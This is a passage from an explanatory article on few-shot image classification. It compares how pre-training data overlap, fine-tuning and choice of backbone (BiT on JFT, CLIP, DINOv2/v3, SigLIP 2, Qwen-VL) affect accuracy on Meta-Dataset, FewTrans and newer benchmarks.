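JFT's benefit was very uneven. It added 15 points on Aircraft but only two on Fungi. A collection that large could contain some of the test images themselves, or it could simply contain many other pictures of aircraft. To find out which mattered, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* trained 50-layer networks on three versions of JFT:

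- the full collection
- a version without images that also appear in the test datasets, which removed about 0.002% of the data
- a version without any classes related to aircraft, birds or fungi, which removed about 3%

The last column gives the same kind of network trained only on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Full JFT | Without test images | Without related classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.1 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 77.4 |
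| Birds | 92.5 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 90.8 |
| Fungi | 56.0 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Average of eight datasets | 74.1 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 |

Removing the duplicates made almost no difference, so BiT's success does not come from having seen the test images. Removing the related classes lowered accuracy by 14 points on Aircraft and 13 on Birds. Accuracy on the other datasets changed by less than three points, which is within their margins of error.

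Accuracy on Fungi hardly changed either, although the caption to the paper's chart of these results lists fungi among the classes that mattered. Perhaps JFT had few useful fungus classes to begin with. The largest Big Transfer network did much better on Fungi after training on ImageNet-21k (70.7%) than on JFT (62.6%), even though ImageNet-21k has far fewer images.

Coverage of the target classes can matter more than the number of pre-training images. JFT without its bird classes still had about 290 million images, but a network trained on them scored 11.6 points lower on Birds than one trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, which include birds.

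Fine-tuning could change every weight in all these networks on each task's support set, but even with up to 500 labelled images it did not make up for the missing bird classes. Relevant pre-training and fine-tuning are therefore only partial substitutes for each other, and the best results on a difficult dataset may require both.

### What "out-of-domain" means for a web-trained model

Aircraft is out-of-domain by Meta-Dataset's definition for a network trained on JFT, even though the network learned from many other pictures of aircraft. The class-removal experiment suggests that this indirect coverage matters far more than a few duplicate images. Indirect coverage is also much harder to check for than duplicates when the training set has hundreds of millions of web images.

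Hu and colleagues defend using such models, arguing that some class overlap is almost unavoidable and that the standard benchmark already contains it, since ImageNet shares classes with Birds, Aircraft and MSCOCO. In their view, overlap is a problem when comparing meta-learning algorithms, but not when measuring how quickly a system can build a classifier from a few labels.

They also doubt that overlapping images explain their results. DINO's pre-training included ImageNet's test images, but the version of CLIP they used was trained on a different collection and did about as well. This argument addresses only that known overlap, and CLIP's training data could have others.

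Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, warning that web-trained models may answer from memorised knowledge instead of learning from the support images. They cite work by Kravets and colleagues, who made CLIP forget the test classes and found that existing few-shot methods then became much less accurate.

Which view is right depends on what the test is for. A birdwatching app benefits from a backbone that already distinguishes most bird species, and its developer has no reason to exclude that knowledge. A factory with a new type of machine part can't expect the same help, so a high score on Birds is a poor predictor of how well the backbone will work there, and results on unusual images are more relevant.

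### Fine-tuning CLIP on a newer benchmark

In a 2026 paper, Luo and colleagues argue that Meta-Dataset is unsuitable for testing today's large pre-trained models because it lacks class names, shrinks or alters the images unnaturally and provides too many examples. Their replacement, FewTrans, has ten datasets, five of them shared with Meta-Dataset. Its tasks have 2 to 15 classes and at most ten support images per class.

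Two experiments use the same tasks, so we can compare a frozen backbone trained on a huge dataset with a fine-tuned one trained on a smaller dataset. The frozen backbone is CLIP's image encoder with a linear head, and the fine-tuned one is ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | CLIP, frozen | CLIP, fine-tuned | Gain for CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
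| Plant diseases | 84.2 | 75.3 | 83.7 | +8.4 |
| Quick Draw | 75.1 | 70.8 | 78.9 | +8.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 86.4 | 81.5 | 87.6 | +6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 | +4.3 |
| Textures | 73.9 | 76.7 | 79.9 | +3.2 |
| Aircraft | 55.7 | 68.0 | 70.7 | +2.7 |
| Fungi | 60.8 | 56.8 | 58.9 | +2.1 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 89.1 | 91.6 | 93.0 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 74.6 | 72.1 | 73.1 | +1.0 |
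| VGG Flower | 90.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 | +0.4 |
| Average | 77.9 | 77.2 | 81.0 | +3.8 |

Fine-tuning improved CLIP on every dataset, though the gains on flowers and sketches are within the margin of error. The fine-tuned ImageNet network beat frozen CLIP on six of the ten datasets, including Quick Draw and plant diseases. Frozen CLIP was 12 points better on Aircraft, perhaps because web captions often name the aircraft in a photograph.

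The average gain of 3.8 points is about half the gain for CLIP in the 2023 comparison. The choice of datasets probably explains some of the difference, since FewTrans leaves out Omniglot and Traffic Signs, two of the datasets where fine-tuning helped PMF most. The 2023 comparison also used better-tuned learning rates, while FewTrans combines the predictions of several settings without using extra labels.

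TSA's adapters adapted CLIP better than full fine-tuning did. They averaged 82.3%, 5.1 points above the frozen version, and reached 64.5% on Fungi, a gain of 7.7 points.

The choice of backbone affected accuracy more than the choice of adaptation method. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for a ResNet-50 to 85.3% for a base-sized DINOv2 model. The eight methods that changed CLIP's backbone or its inputs all scored between 81.0% and 82.3%. A user who can choose freely should therefore pick a good backbone first, then decide whether to adapt it, and then how.

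CLIP can also classify images *zero-shot*, using class names but no support images. This method reached 92.9% on CIFAR-100, more than the fine-tuned image encoder in the table. But it reached only 46.0% on plant diseases and 38.7% on Fungi, where many names are scientific Latin. Fine-tuning the image and text encoders together raised these two scores to 77.2% and 54.8%, but added only two points on CIFAR-100.

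CLIP gained more from adaptation on datasets whose class names contain rarer words. Luo and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on few examples of such words. However, rare names often belong to things that seldom appear in web photographs, so a lack of similar training images could produce the same correlation.

### DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Newer backbones leave even less room for improvement on ordinary photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a frozen model with seven billion parameters and a linear head scored 99.7% on Flowers, 92.4% on Birds, 88.2% on Aircraft and 87.2% on Textures. The head was trained on each dataset's full training set, so few-shot accuracy would be lower. None of the twelve datasets in this test contains drawings, handwritten characters or road signs.

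*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) found that changing the backbone still helps on specialised images. It continued training DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP, on images from the new domain, using information that came with the images instead of class labels. SigLIP 2 improved on all four datasets tested. On one, a set of satellite images, accuracy on the worst-classified group of images rose from 30.0% to 36.8%.

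This kind of adaptation shows that SigLIP 2's original features were not the best available for those domains. But it happens once per domain and requires many images, so it can't show how much fine-tuning on a support set of 25 images would help.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, offer another way to use a few examples without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues found that the obvious approach, putting the labelled images and the query in one prompt, often works badly. When they replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter model, averaged only 27.8% accuracy on 5-way tasks, where guessing would average 20%.

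Their alternative compares images in pairs. The model receives each support image in turn with the query image, and is prompted to answer whether both belong to the same class. The score the model gives to the word "Yes" measures their similarity. The method then chooses the class with the highest average score.

The table gives accuracy with one labelled image per class and no class names. The first three models are frozen image encoders with a nearest-neighbour rule, and the last two use the paired prompts. The standard datasets include Aircraft and Birds. The new datasets are Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and Arabic sign language.

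| Model | Aircraft | Birds | Six standard datasets | Six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.0 | 80.6 | 73.6 | 56.1 |
| DINOv2 | 64.6 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 63.7 |
| SigLIP | 85.2 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 92.8 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 91.1 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 68.9 |

On Birds, frozen DINOv2 classifies almost 98% of images correctly with one example per class, so fine-tuning could add very little. All five models do worse on the new datasets, where the best language model leads SigLIP by only 1.4 points. The language model also needs a separate pass through a much larger network for every pair of images.

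The new datasets may still be familiar to these models. Wang and colleagues chose them partly because zero-shot accuracy was low, but accuracy can be low even when a model's features separate the classes, if it can't match them to their names. CLIP scored 39.9% on hieroglyphs from the names alone but 80.4% with one example of each and no names, so its features already separated most of the symbols. Sign language looks more like a gap in the frozen features, since DINOv2 reached only 40.2% and CLIP 41.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL reached 76.5%.

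None of these models was fine-tuned on a task's support set. Wang and colleagues did fine-tune Qwen3-VL beforehand, on 1,000 simulated tasks from mini-ImageNet. With class names in the prompt, this raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 95.7% on the standard datasets and from 76.9% to 80.8% on the new ones. The vision layers stayed frozen, so the improvement came from better use of the image features the model already had.
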